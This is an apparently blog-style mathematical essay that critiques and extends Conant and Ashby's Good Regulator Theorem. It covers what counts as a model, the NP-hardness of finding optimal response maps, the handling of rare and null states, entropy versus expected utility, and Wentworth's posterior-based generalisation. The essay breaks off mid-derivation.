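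Not every reader could tell which relation Conant and Ashby had chosen. The mathematician John Baez, quoted in a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, got stuck on their paper because it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. So he wrote down his own guess at what the theorem was meant to be.

### Functions, homomorphisms and isomorphisms

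A *function* from states to responses assigns one response to each state and need not preserve any structure. A *homomorphism* is a function that does preserve some structure. For example, the function that maps every whole number to "odd" or "even" preserves addition, because knowing whether two numbers are odd or even is enough to work out whether their sum is (odd plus odd is even, odd plus even is odd). It still loses detail, since 3 and 7 both become "odd". An *isomorphism* is a homomorphism that is one-to-one and covers everything on the other side, so it loses no detail and can be reversed.

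The abstract of the 1970 paper describes an isomorphism, but the proof establishes only a function, h, from states to responses. In the three-state example there are only two responses, so at least two states must share one, and h can't be one-to-one as an isomorphism requires.

Calling h a homomorphism implies that it preserves some structure, but the theorem treats S and R as bare sets and doesn't describe how one state leads to the next. Conant and Ashby do discuss a definition that would include this, taken from Hartmanis and Stearns, in which one machine is a homomorphic image of another if maps between their inputs, internal states and outputs carry every step of the first machine onto a step of the second.

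An optimal h can fail this test. Suppose that the three states of the example repeat in the order s1, s2, s3, so that each has probability 1/3. Responding with r1, r1 and r2 respectively is then optimal, producing outcome a two-thirds of the time and outcome c the rest, for an entropy of about 0.918 bits. Each state determines the next, but r1 is followed sometimes by r1 and sometimes by r2. The present response therefore doesn't determine the next one, so the responses have no rule of succession that mirrors the system's.

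### When the regulator and the system share an input

Conant and Ashby claim a stronger relation for cases in which one input acts on both the system and the regulator, as when a snowfall changes the state of the runways and also the instructions from the tower. Write σ(i) for the state that input i produces and ρ(i) for the response that it produces. The claim is that there is a single function h with

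ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i

The argument is that the regulator must be a homomorphism or isomorphism of the system because it has the same input as the system and an output related to the system's output.

The equation adds the constraint that the regulator must respond in the same way to any two inputs that put the system in the same state.

Minimal entropy and the absence of randomness don't guarantee this, though. Suppose there are four possible weather readings, of which two lead to s1, one to s2 and one to s3. Suppose the regulator can also give the response r3 from the previous section, which has the same outcome in s1 as r1. It could then give r1 after one of the two s1 readings and r3 after the other. Both lead to outcome a, so the entropy can still be minimal. The regulator also never acts at random, because each reading fixes the response. Yet no h fits this regulator, because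 h(s1) would have to be both r1 and r3.

To exclude this regulator, one has to count different responses to the same state as unnecessary complexity, even when the input explains the difference. With that understanding the stronger claim holds, and Wentworth agrees that the original proof works for a regulator that sees only an input, provided that the input determines the state. (If it doesn't, the regulator has at best a posterior, a probability distribution over the states.)

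### A constant map and an identity map

One of the two best regulators in the three-state example is a constant map that gives r1 in every state. It needs no sensor, and someone could build it by jamming a switch in one position. It also satisfies the equation for a shared input, whatever the inputs are, and it is a model of the system by Conant and Ashby's definition.

The other optimal regulator gives r1 in s1 and s2 and r2 in s3. Before seeing any response, an observer's uncertainty about the state is H(S) ≈ 1.485 bits. Seeing this regulator's response reduces that uncertainty by 0.722 bits on average, while seeing the jammed switch's response doesn't reduce it at all. Both regulators are optimal and deterministic, so the theorem's sense of "model" doesn't require the response to carry any information about the system.

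*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves its own theorem about what capable agents must have learned. Its main complaint about the 1970 theorem is that it establishes only a deterministic policy, possibly one with the same action in every state, and the paper doesn't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. An online explainer of the 1970 theorem takes a similar view, and its author prefers to read the theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy.

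The constant map in the example is accurate only about which response to give. It correctly reflects that the same response is best in every state, so a regulator has nothing to keep track of. But it omits that the system's three states have different possible outcomes, and that the two responses have different effects in each state.

Wentworth objects from the opposite direction, calling the paper's notion of a model "rather silly" because a regulator could simply return the state it receives. This identity map can be optimal. In idealised noise-cancelling headphones, for example, the state is the sound pressure arriving from outside, the response is the pressure the headphones subtract, and the outcome is the difference. Subtracting exactly what arrives always leaves silence, so the outcome entropy is zero. The regulator only needs to be a wire from a microphone to a speaker, however complicated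 the source of the noise is.

Unlike the constant map, the identity map is one-to-one, so it preserves all the information about the state. It is a better replica than the little Chartres. But people usually build models to find out something they can't observe directly, and the regulator doesn't seem to work anything out, because it receives the exact state before it acts. In the comments beneath *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader asks what type of object the regulator takes in and gives out. Wentworth replies that Conant and Ashby deliberately left this undefined, along with the causal structure, and that the theorem becomes trivial in some of the arrangements they allow, including feedback control.

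Any function from states to responses counts as a model under this definition, including the one that regulates worst. In the three-state example, a regulator that gives r1 in s1, r2 in s2 and r1 in s3 produces three different outcomes and an entropy of 1.485 bits, more than twice the minimum, but it is still a model because its response is a function of the state. A regulator fails to be a model in this sense only if its response varies while the state stays the same.

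### Behaviour and internal structure

Two heating controllers might give the same boiler setting for every outdoor temperature. One has a printed table of settings. The other simulates the loss of heat through the walls, tries out each setting in the simulation, and picks the one that works best. An engineer would say that only the second uses a model of the house. But both have the same h, and Conant and Ashby describe a regulator entirely by p(R|S), so their theorem applies to both in the same way.

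Wentworth says that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves like one that first reconstructs the state from its input and then chooses a response using the state alone. This doesn't mean that it actually reconstructs the state internally. Thobani makes the same criticism of people who cite the theorem as proof that an agent needs an internal model of the world, arguing that the theorem's definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one.

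A regulator might also hold information about its system in some other form. *Homunculomorphisms • 2* (2016), a reply to a blog post by Baez, distinguishes whether a regulator has knowledge of the system from whether it holds that knowledge as a model. The theorem settles neither question. The jammed switch carries no information about the present state, and the printed table may have come from a simulation of the house or from years of trial and error.

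In their closing discussion, Conant and Ashby write that successful regulation implies that someone has built a sufficiently similar model, either explicitly or simply by improving the regulator, which would include trial and error. This is consistent if "model" means the response map h. But they also say that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment, and neurologists had been asking about more than a response map. A knee-jerk reflex responds to a tap in a regular way, so it too is a function of the state. An experimenter who learns that the brain must be a model in this sense has no reason to expect it to contain a simulation, a store of facts, or anything else that a table of reflexes lacks.

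Later theorems don't automatically escape this objection. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and they show how to extract it from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. This definition is far more demanding, since such a model predicts what will happen. But they say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Virgo and colleagues avoid the objection differently, by asking when an observer can interpret a system as having a model.

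### Which states belong together

h groups the states by the response they get, even if it is a poor guide to what is inside the regulator. In the second optimal regulator of the example, s1 and s2 form one group and s3 another. In the constant regulator, all three states are in one group.

This grouping shows which differences between states the regulator may ignore, but not what the outcomes are. Suppose a new outcome table had a for r1 in s1 and s2, a for r2 in s3, and b everywhere else. The map r1, r1, r2 would again be optimal, now with zero entropy, because a would always occur. Someone who has only the map can't tell the two tables apart, and so can't tell whether s3 leads to the usual outcome or an exceptional one.

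States can also be grouped by outcome, and this grouping determines H(Z). The two optimal regulators group the states differently by response, but both give s1 and s2 the outcome a and s3 a different outcome. To find a good h, a designer first decides which states should share an outcome, then looks up a response that produces that outcome in each state.

The outcome table limits which states can share an outcome, but the best grouping also depends on p(S). Suppose the probabilities of s1, s2 and s3 change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with the outcome table unchanged. If s1 and s2 both still lead to a, that outcome occurs 70% of the time and the entropy rises to 0.881 bits. If s1 and s3 both lead to b instead, that outcome occurs 80% of the time and the entropy is 0.722 bits. To get b in s1, the regulator has to give r2 instead of r1, so the best response to s1 changes although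 s1 is as likely as before.

The probabilities don't have to change that much. In the following table, p(s1) stays at 0.5 while the other two probabilities gradually swap values. The third pairing, in which s2 and s3 both lead to outcome c, has an entropy of 1 bit in every row.

| p(s2) | p(s3) | H(Z) with s1 and s2 at a | H(Z) with s1 and s3 at b | Best response to s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.722 bits | 0.881 bits | r1 |
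| 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.795 bits | 0.827 bits | r1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | r1 or r2 |
| 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.827 bits | 0.795 bits | r2 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.881 bits | 0.722 bits | r2 |

In this example the best regulator always leaves the rarest state on its own and pairs the other two, so s1's partner changes from s2 to s3 when s3 becomes more probable than s2. The minimum entropy changes continuously at that point, but the response to s1 jumps from one value to the other. A regulator that still uses the old map just after the switch does only slightly worse than the best one. If s2 has probability 0.24 and s3 has 0.26, its outcome entropy is about 0.03 bits above the minimum.

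So h isn't a model of the system if "the system" means the states and what the responses do in them, since all of that stayed the same. The map also reflects how often each state occurs, which no one can learn from a single observation. Someone has to count states over many occasions, or use such a count to set the response to s1 in advance.

### A model that changes over time

In their last comment on the theorem, Conant and Ashby conclude that, because h depends on p(S), a system whose statistics vary with time needs a time-varying model.

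The condition that p(S) stay roughly constant over the period is important. Suppose a year has two equal halves, and the three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first half and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. One regulator gives r1 all year. Another gives r1 throughout the first half, then switches to the best map for the second half, giving r2 in s1 and r1 in the other two states.

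| Regulator | H(Z), first half | H(Z), second half | H(Z), whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always r1 | 0.722 bits | 0.881 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Switches at mid-year | 0.722 bits | 0.722 bits | 1 bit |

The switching regulator is at least as good as the one that never switches in each half of the year, but worse over the whole year. It produces outcome a 80% of the time and outcome b 20% in the first half, then a 20% and b 80% in the second, so each outcome occurs half the time over the year. The regulator that never switches produces a 75% of the time and b 25% over the year, and no regulator can have a lower outcome entropy for the year, even if it knows the date.

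Whether the best regulator is a time-varying model depends on the period over which the designer measures entropy. The switch is right if the household mainly wants regular results within each season, and the constant map is right if it wants the same result all year. In their comment, Conant and Ashby take the first view without discussing the second, and the definition of H(Z) does not specify which period to use.

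### When the probabilities make no difference

The same online explainer states, apparently in contradiction to Conant and Ashby, that changing the distribution over states changes the final entropy but not the optimal regulator. This is correct for the explainer's own example, a table in which one outcome, z1, is reachable from every state. A regulator that always produces z1 gives an outcome entropy of zero whatever the probabilities are.

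A slightly wider class of tables has the same property. Suppose the heating in a house has a fault on some nights. On normal nights the controller can reach 21 °C, whatever the weather. On faulty nights the rooms fall to 10 °C whatever the controller does, and they never fall to 10 °C on normal nights. A controller that produces 21 °C on every normal night is optimal however common the faults are. With any regulator, you can tell from the outcome whether there was a fault, so H(Z) can't be lower than the uncertainty about whether there was one. With this controller, H(Z) equals that uncertainty.

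A single map is optimal under every distribution exactly when the states can be divided into blocks so that states in different blocks share no reachable outcome and all the states in each block share at least one. To see why this is necessary, suppose two states share a reachable outcome and each has probability close to one half. The entropy is nearly zero if the map sends both to that outcome, but at least about 1 bit if it sends them to different outcomes. A map that is optimal under every distribution must therefore send every such pair to the same outcome, and the blocks are the groups of states that it sends to the same outcome.

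In the three-state example, every pair of states has an outcome in common, so a map that suited every distribution would have to send all three states to one outcome, which is impossible. The map must send some pairs to different outcomes, and only p(S) determines which choice gives the lowest outcome entropy. The explainer's remark therefore holds for regulators that can succeed completely, and for a few others, but it fails in general for partial success, the case that made entropy attractive as a measure.

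### Finding h is a covering problem

Computer scientists have studied the problem of choosing which states should share an outcome under another name. Each outcome has a list of the states from which some response can reach it. In the example, a has the list {s1, s2}, b has {s1, s3} and c has {s2, s3}. The problem is to assign each state to one of the lists that contain it so that the entropy of the total probabilities assigned to the lists is as small as possible. By the lemma in the 1970 proof, this minimum is also the minimum of H(Z) over all regulators, including random ones.

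Halperin and Karp (2005) introduced this as *The Minimum-Entropy Set Cover Problem*, with equally likely elements in place of states. They were interested in computational biology. A person inherits two versions of each stretch of DNA, and laboratory data often don't determine which combination of versions the person has. Assigning many people's data to as few common versions as the data allow gives a low-entropy assignment, which in a simplified setting is also the most probable explanation of the data.

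Any such problem can be turned into a regulation problem. The regulator gets one response for each list. That response leads to the list's outcome in every state that belongs to the list. In any other state, it leads to some outcome already available there. A general method for finding h would therefore also solve every minimum-entropy set cover problem. Halperin and Karp proved that minimum-entropy set cover is NP-hard, so finding h is NP-hard too. This means that no method can find the exact optimum for every table in time polynomial in the table's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

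A designer can still get fairly close with the *greedy algorithm*. Find the outcome whose list has the largest total probability, and send all the states on the list to it. Remove those states, and repeat with the ones that remain. For the three-state example this means sending s1 and s2 to a, with a total of 0.8, and then sending s3 to b or c. That is the optimum. A slightly larger example shows how the algorithm can go wrong:

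| System state | Probability | Reachable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.24 | a |
| s2 | 0.24 | b |
| s3 | 0.26 | a, c |
| s4 | 0.26 | b, c |

Outcome c covers the most probability, 0.52, so the greedy algorithm sends s3 and s4 there first. That leaves s1 alone at a and s2 alone at b, for an entropy of about 1.48 bits. Sending s3 to a and s4 to b instead would have produced two outcomes with probability 0.5 each and an entropy of 1 bit.

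However, Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret proved in *Tight Results on Minimum Entropy Set Cover* that the greedy algorithm's entropy is never more than log₂ e ≈ 1.443 bits above the minimum. They extended this result to elements with unequal probabilities, as a regulator with an arbitrary p(S) requires. They also showed that guaranteeing any smaller fixed error for every table is NP-hard. Halperin and Karp had earlier claimed a bound of 3 bits, which was correct, but their proof contained an error, and a simple repair gives only about 5.89 bits.

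The guarantee allows the greedy regulator at most 1.443 bits more outcome entropy than the best regulator. We can read 2 to the power H(Z) as an effective number of outcomes, since it equals k when k outcomes are equally likely. An extra 1.443 bits multiplies this number by e, about 2.72. If the best regulator of a large system has an effective 100 outcomes, the greedy one has at most 272. In the three-state example the guarantee is useless, because the bound of 0.722 + 1.443 = 2.165 bits is higher than the 1.585 bits that even the worst regulator produces.

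Halperin and Karp also found a family of slower algorithms that, with equally likely elements, come within any chosen percentage of the minimum entropy. Cardinal and colleagues explain that this doesn't conflict with the hardness result, because the error is a percentage of the minimum rather than a fixed number of bits. An error of 1% is only 0.1 bits if the minimum is 10 bits, but it is 2 bits if the minimum is 200 bits, which is worse than the greedy guarantee.

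The best map may be very hard to find even when the regulator has only two responses, such as switching something on or off. Each state then has at most two reachable outcomes, as in the original three-state example. One can draw the outcomes as points and each state as a line between the two outcomes it can reach, and the regulator chooses one end of every line. Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2010) report in *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that this version is still NP-hard.

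They also give a quick rule for this version when all the states are equally likely: each state goes to whichever of its two outcomes is reachable from more states, with ties broken in any way. The rule uses only the outcome table, so it can be applied to one state at a time without knowing the responses chosen for the others, even though the best response to one state depends on all the rest. Ignoring that dependence leaves the entropy at most 1 bit above the minimum.

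A designer who instead uses Ashby's variety, and so wants as few different outcomes as possible, faces the older *minimum set cover* problem. The greedy algorithm picks whichever outcome covers the most remaining states, and it guarantees only that the number of outcomes is within a factor of 1 + ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of states. For a thousand states the factor is about 7.9, and no fast algorithm can do much better under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. By the entropy measure, the factor stays at 2.72 for any number of states. Cardinal and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty for using too many sets. Each extra outcome always raises the count by one, but even many extra outcomes add little entropy if the states the regulator sends to them are rare.

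## States with zero or very small probability

A regulator that follows the greedy algorithm may produce the wrong outcome in some states and still come close to the minimum entropy, because mistakes add little to H(Z) when the states are rare and nothing when they have probability zero. The entropy criterion therefore leaves the response unconstrained only in states with probability zero if the regulator has to reach the exact minimum, but also in states with a small positive probability if it just has to come close.

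### A listed state that never occurs

Suppose the three-state example has a fourth state, s4, with probability zero, in which the response r1 leads to outcome a and r2 leads to a new outcome, d. The probability of d is p(s4) · p(r2|s4), which is zero even if the regulator always gives r2 in s4. The minimum of H(Z) is still 0.722 bits, and a regulator can reach it with r1 in s4, with r2, or with any mixture of the two, even if d is an explosion.

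The lemma's proof moves a probability of Δ from one response to another, so it fails in a *null state*, a listed state with probability zero, where there is no probability to move. Conant and Ashby state the lemma for every state in S. They claim that the set of outcomes ψ(ri, sj) with joint probability p(ri, sj) above zero has only one element. For a null state, every joint probability is zero, so the set is empty. They then restate the lemma with the conditional probability p(ri|sj), which can be positive even in a null state. That version also fails, because an optimal regulator can choose between a and d by coin toss in the null state s4. Both versions hold only on the *support* of p(S), the set of states with positive probability.

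The theorem still holds when some states have zero probability (null states). The last step of the proof keeps one response for each state and drops the others, and in a null state this choice has no effect on H(Z). The response map h is therefore still defined on the whole of S, but its values at the null states are arbitrary. With k null states and m responses, each optimal map on the support extends to mᵏ deterministic maps on S, all with the same entropy. With four responses, three null states give 64 maps and ten give just over a million. Each of these maps is a model of the system by Conant and Ashby's definition, including the one that gives the most harmful response in every null state.

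Simplicity doesn't help to choose among them. Conant and Ashby's requirement that every p(R|S) be 0 or 1 rules out the coin toss in s4 but doesn't determine which response should replace it. Thobani's measure, H(R|S), doesn't even rule out the coin toss, since it weights the randomness in each state by the state's probability.

The argument in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* requires every state to have nonzero probability, although the explainer claims to need no assumptions about the distribution over S. It writes the contribution of state sj to an outcome as P(R = ri|S = sj) · P(S = sj), then lowers the entropy by raising the first factor, which has no effect if the second is zero. The proof in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* compares two responses to the same observation in four cases. Null observations fall under the fourth, in which both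 responses give the same overall distribution of outcomes, so either can be chosen. But the post then infers that the two responses must also lead to the same distribution *given* the observation. That inference fails for a null observation, as r1 and r2 in s4 show.

### Never, or not yet

A listed state can have probability zero because Conant and Ashby define p(S) by relative frequencies, and a state that hasn't happened yet has a frequency of zero in any finite record. Suppose a heating engineer has 1,000 nights of weather data, none of them colder than −20 °C. If colder nights had a probability of 0.003, a record of this length would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the engineer takes the probabilities from this record, minimising entropy gives no guidance for a night at −25 °C, though one may well come.

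Removing the zero-probability states from S would repair the lemma, which would again hold for every state in S. The controller would still have to act at −25 °C, and the theorem would still not constrain what it does. Under Sommerhoff's goal-set condition, by contrast, removing such a night would remove a requirement that the controller has to meet.

### The best outcome for a rare state

Now suppose that a state has a positive probability ε, perhaps one in a million. The proof can again move probability from one outcome to another, so exact optimality constrains this state as fully as any other. If the responses to all the other states are held fixed, the regulator should send this state to whichever of its reachable outcomes is already most probable.

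To prove this, let q be the probability that the other states together give to some outcome, and write f(x) = −x log₂ x for the contribution of an outcome with probability x to the entropy. Sending the rare state to this outcome raises its probability from q to q + ε and leaves the other outcomes alone. The entropy changes by

A(q) = f(q + ε) − f(q)

and differentiating with respect to q gives

dA/dq = log₂ [q / (q + ε)]

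The fraction is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and A falls as q grows. The best choice is therefore the reachable outcome with the largest q. If two outcomes tie for the largest, either is optimal, but by the lemma a mixture of them is not. This holds for any nonzero ε.

Every optimal regulator follows this rule in every state of its support, but a regulator can follow the rule everywhere without being optimal. One example is the regulator with an entropy of 0.881 bits that no single change could improve.

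The rule has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose that 99% of the aircraft arriving at an airport land normally, and almost all the rest meet fog and have to divert. For one arrival in a million, the runway is blocked, and the tower can either divert the aircraft or let it hit the obstruction. Diversion already has a probability of about 0.01 because of the fog, whereas no other arrivals end in collision. Diverting the aircraft is therefore optimal, because it makes the outcome entropy about 0.000015 bits lower than a collision would.

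At an airport without fog, aircraft land in all the other states, so neither diversions nor collisions occur in them. Entropy is then the same for either outcome, and a collision is as good as a diversion by the entropy criterion. If collisions were more common than diversions in the other states, minimizing entropy would require the tower to cause another collision. The blocked runway and the tower's options are the same in all three cases, but the ranking of those options depends on the outcomes in the common states.

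A very rare state occasionally determines the best response to a common one. In the three-state example, outcomes b and c are equally good in s3, which occurs a fifth of the time. If we add a state with a probability of one in a million from which only b is reachable, b gains a small probability from that state, so sending s3 to b gives lower entropy than sending it to c. The difference is only about 0.000019 bits, but c is no longer optimal because the entropy must be at its exact minimum.

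The set of optimal maps can change abruptly when a probability rises from zero to any positive number, although the minimum entropy changes continuously. No designer could detect such a change from experience. Ruling out a probability of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million occasions on which the state didn't occur, or more than 8,000 years for a controller that acts once a night.

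### What it costs to get a rare state wrong

Near-optimality is a more realistic standard, and it is easiest to study when one outcome is reachable from every state, so that the minimum entropy is zero. Suppose a regulator produces this outcome in every state except one, which has probability ε. Its outcome entropy is

g(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

This is the *binary entropy* of ε, written g here because h already stands for the response map. If a designer counted errors instead, the penalty for the mistake would be the expected error, ε.

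| Expected error, ε | Entropy cost, g(ε) | g(ε) divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 bits | 11.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000021 bits | 21.4 |

A rare failure adds more entropy relative to its frequency than a common one does. The ratio in the last column is close to log₂(1/ε) + 1.44, so it grows by about one bit each time ε halves. This growth is too slow to offset the rarity, so the expected error and the added entropy both go to zero as ε does. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.000001, the expected error shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the added entropy by a factor of about 3,800.

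This extra weight arises only when the failure produces an outcome that otherwise never occurs. Suppose that outcome a has probability 0.8 and b has probability 0.2, and that the regulator sends a one-in-a-million state to b when it could have sent it to a. This raises the entropy by about ε log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2ε, or 0.000002 bits, roughly a tenth of the figure in the table. When the wrong outcome is already common, the increase is proportional to ε, and it shrinks as that outcome becomes more common.

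### What a low entropy rules out

An upper limit on the entropy also limits how often mistakes can lead to an outcome other than the most common one. Suppose that H(Z) is at most 0.01 bits, and let δ be the total probability of all other outcomes. Entropy is the average surprise, and no outcome is less surprising than the most common one, so H(Z) is at least −log₂(1 − δ). The most common outcome must therefore have a probability of at least 2^(−0.01) ≈ 0.993.

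A sharper bound comes from a formula that *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives for mixtures of outcomes that don't overlap. Applied here, it splits the entropy into the uncertainty about whether the regulator deviates from its usual outcome and the uncertainty about which deviation occurs:

H(Z) = g(δ) + δ · H(Z | a deviation occurs)

The last term can't be negative, so g(δ) ≤ 0.01. Since g rises steadily between 0 and 0.5, this means that δ is at most about 0.00086. The same calculation for other limits gives:

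| H(Z) is at most | All deviations together have probability at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.013 |
| 0.01 bits | 0.00086 |
| 0.001 bits | 0.000065 |
| 0.0001 bits | 0.0000053 |

For a regulator without randomness, an entropy of at most 0.01 bits guarantees the usual outcome in every state more probable than 0.00086. A rarer state can lead to any outcome, provided that all the deviations together keep the entropy within the limit. Suppose that the list includes thousands of states with a probability of one in a million each. The regulator can mishandle 860 of them if they all lead to the same wrong outcome, but only 467 if each leads to a different one. Different wrong outcomes add more entropy than a repeated one because they make the last term in the formula greater than zero.

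A limit of 0.01 bits is strict for a household, since it allows about one bad night in three years. At an airport with 500 arrivals a day, it allows three bad arrivals a week. Suppose that an animal faces one state a day and that every deviation is fatal. With δ = 0.00086, the animal meets the 0.01-bit limit each day, but its chance of surviving a year is only about 73%, and its chance of surviving ten years is about 4%. H(Z) doesn't capture this cumulative risk because it measures the spread of outcomes on a single occasion.

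The guarantee is weaker still when no outcome is reachable from every state. In the three-state example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.251 and 0.249, pairing s1 with s3 instead of s2 changes the response to s1 but raises the outcome entropy by only about 0.003 bits. A regulator within 0.01 bits of the minimum can therefore respond to s1, the most common state, in a way that no optimal regulator does.

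### Rarity and stakes

Most people would worry less about the number of rare mistakes than about their consequences. Suppose an airport's tower makes two kinds of avoidable mistake. One delays an aircraft on 1% of arrivals, and the other causes a collision on one arrival in a million. If a collision is as bad as L delays, the expected loss per arrival, measured in delays, is 0.01 from delays and L/1,000,000 from collisions. Collisions contribute more to the expected loss if L exceeds 10,000, which it surely does.

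The entropy criterion does not take L into account. Judged separately, the delays add 0.081 bits of entropy and the collisions add 0.000021 bits, so a designer who follows the criterion and has time to fix only one would fix the delays, however many people die in a collision.

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility, where a number u(Z) expresses how good each outcome is. The expected utility is a sum over the regulator's possible observations X, and each term has the form

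P[X] × (expected utility of the response, given X)

The regulator can therefore choose the best response to each observation separately. For a rare observation, a small P[X] reduces the value of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is best, and neither do the responses to other observations. When an airport's runway is blocked, diverting a plane is better than letting it collide, whether or not there is fog at other times of the year. Wentworth notes that a regulator minimizing entropy can't choose its responses separately in this way.

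Expected utility also gives a better guarantee for regulators that are only nearly optimal. If the regulator's expected utility is within τ of the maximum, then a mistake with probability ε and loss L is possible only if ε · L ≤ τ. For any positive ε, a large enough loss rules the mistake out. At ε = 0, however, the product is zero for every finite loss, so null inputs drop out of the sum just as null states drop out of H(Z). (In the version of the theorem where a second observation selects a game, the probability of each game is a weight of the same kind.)

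A designer can make the entropy reflect how bad an outcome is by adding noise to the record of bad outcomes, as in the coin-toss construction. If a disaster has probability ε and the designer adds L fair coin tosses to its record, the entropy becomes g(ε) + εL. With 20,000 tosses and ε at one in a million, the second term is 0.02 bits, nearly a thousand times the first, and the entropy exceeds a limit of 0.01 bits that it would meet without the tosses.

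Entropy suits Conant and Ashby's example of a trawler's catch, because a species that turns up once in a million catches does no harm and needs little weight. But the same measure causes problems when applied to survival, where some of the rarest states are also the most dangerous.

### Conditions that cover every state

The entropy criterion constrains the regulator's behavior in every state if all the listed states have positive probability and the regulator is exactly optimal. When one outcome is reachable from all of them, the minimum entropy is zero, and a regulator can reach zero only by producing the same outcome in every state. The average-case criterion then also gives a worst-case guarantee that the outcome will be the same, though that outcome may still be bad.

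For a regulator without randomness, an outcome entropy below g(p), where p is the probability of the rarest state, is enough to rule out any deviation, because the total probability of the deviations is either zero or at least p. If the rarest state has a probability of 0.01, an entropy of 0.08 bits is low enough. If it has a probability of one in a million, the entropy must be below about 0.000021 bits. A designer who knows p(S) and the outcome table can calculate H(Z) that precisely, but estimating it equally well from a record of outcomes would require millions of occasions.

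The heating engineer could give every listed temperature a positive probability by adding one imaginary occurrence of each to the 1,000 real nights before calculating the frequencies. Minimising outcome entropy exactly would then constrain the response at −25 °C, but only through the rule for rare states, under which the response must produce the reachable outcome that is already most common.

The designer can instead impose a worst-case condition such as Sommerhoff's. As with Ashby's variety, it then doesn't matter whether a state has probability zero or one in a million, but the designer still has to choose a goal set that the regulator can reach. At the foggy airport, the regulator can't guarantee a normal landing, but it can guarantee an outcome in a goal set that contains both landings and diversions. That set excludes the collision on the blocked runway, however rarely the runway is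 blocked.

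## From seeing the state to inferring it, and then to many possible tasks

Air traffic controllers can divert aircraft from a blocked runway only if they have some way of telling that it is blocked. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator responds to the exact system state, but real controllers rely on radio reports, radar and alarms, any of which may be wrong. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth first proves a version of the theorem for a regulator that has to infer the state from other data. He then lets the task be chosen later, which allows him to conclude something about what the regulator must store as well as how it behaves.

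### Responding to the posterior

In Wentworth's set-up, the regulator receives an input X that gives it some information about S, though not necessarily all of it. For a particular input x, the *posterior* p(s|x) is the probability of each state given that x has arrived. Success means maximal expected utility, and the expected utility of a response r to the input x is

EU(r|x) = Σ p(s|x) · u(ψ(r, s)), over all states s

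The regulator can maximise this separately for each input, and in the formula x affects the result only through the posterior. Two inputs with the same posterior therefore have the same best responses. If several responses tie, a regulator could use different ones for the two inputs, but Wentworth counts this as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby did with leftover randomness. The response of a simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function of the posterior.

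Suppose that diverting an aircraft causes one delay, landing on a clear runway causes none, and landing on a blocked one is as bad as 50,000 delays. The tower should then divert an aircraft whenever the posterior probability of a blockage is above 1 in 50,000. If a pilot's report and an automatic alarm each raise that probability to 0.1, the tower should respond to both in the same way. If the input reveals the state with certainty, the posterior puts all its probability on one state, so the response is a function of the state, as in the 1970 theorem.

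When a regulator that maximises expected utility sees the state exactly, its best response to a state doesn't depend on how rare the state is. This is no longer true when it has to infer the state, because the posterior depends on p(S). Suppose that the alarm goes off for 99% of blocked runways and also for 1% of clear ones. If the runway is blocked for one arrival in a million, then

p(blocked|alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.000099

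which is above 0.00002, so the tower should divert. If the runway is blocked for only one arrival in ten million, the posterior is about 0.0000099, and the tower should ignore the alarm and let the aircraft land. The alarm is just as reliable in both cases and a collision just as bad.

Like the 1970 theorem, this result concerns only behaviour. A tower that follows a printed rule to divert after every alarm is optimal in the first case, even if it never calculates a posterior.

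### Why entropy is harder

Wentworth wasn't sure whether the posterior version also holds for a regulator that minimises H(Z), because the regulator's response to one input can change the best response to another. He compared this to problems of embedded agency, which concern agents that are part of the world they reason about.

For example, a regulator might receive x1 half the time and x2 the other half. After x1, the state is s1 or s2 with equal probability, and after x2 it is s3 or s4 with equal probability.

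| System state | Outcome of r1 | Outcome of r2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | b |
| s2 | a | c |
| s3 | b | b |
| s4 | c | c |

After x2, the regulator's response makes no difference, and b and c are equally likely. After x1, r1 always produces a, while r2 produces b or c with equal probability. Judged on x1 alone, r1 is better, because its outcome entropy is zero and that of r2 is 1 bit. But over all occasions, r1 gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, an entropy of 1.5 bits, while r2 gives b and c half the time each, an entropy of 1 bit. The regulator with minimal H(Z) therefore uses r2, even though this makes the outcome after x1 less predictable, because x2 already produces b and c.

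In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proves that the theorem still holds. Concavity rules out random choices between responses with different outcome distributions, as it does in the 1970 setting, so it remains to compare two inputs, x and x′, that have the same posterior and positive probabilities p and p′.

Because the posteriors are the same, a given response leads to the same distribution of outcomes after either input. Let D₁ be this distribution for r1 and D₂ the one for r2, and let K be what all the other inputs contribute to the outcome probabilities. If the regulator gives r1 after x and r2 after x′, then

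p(Z) = K + p·D₁ + p′·D₂

Compare this with a regulator that gives r1 after both inputs, and with another that gives r2 after both:

Q₁ = K + (p + p′)·D₁

Q₂ = K + (p + p′)·D₂

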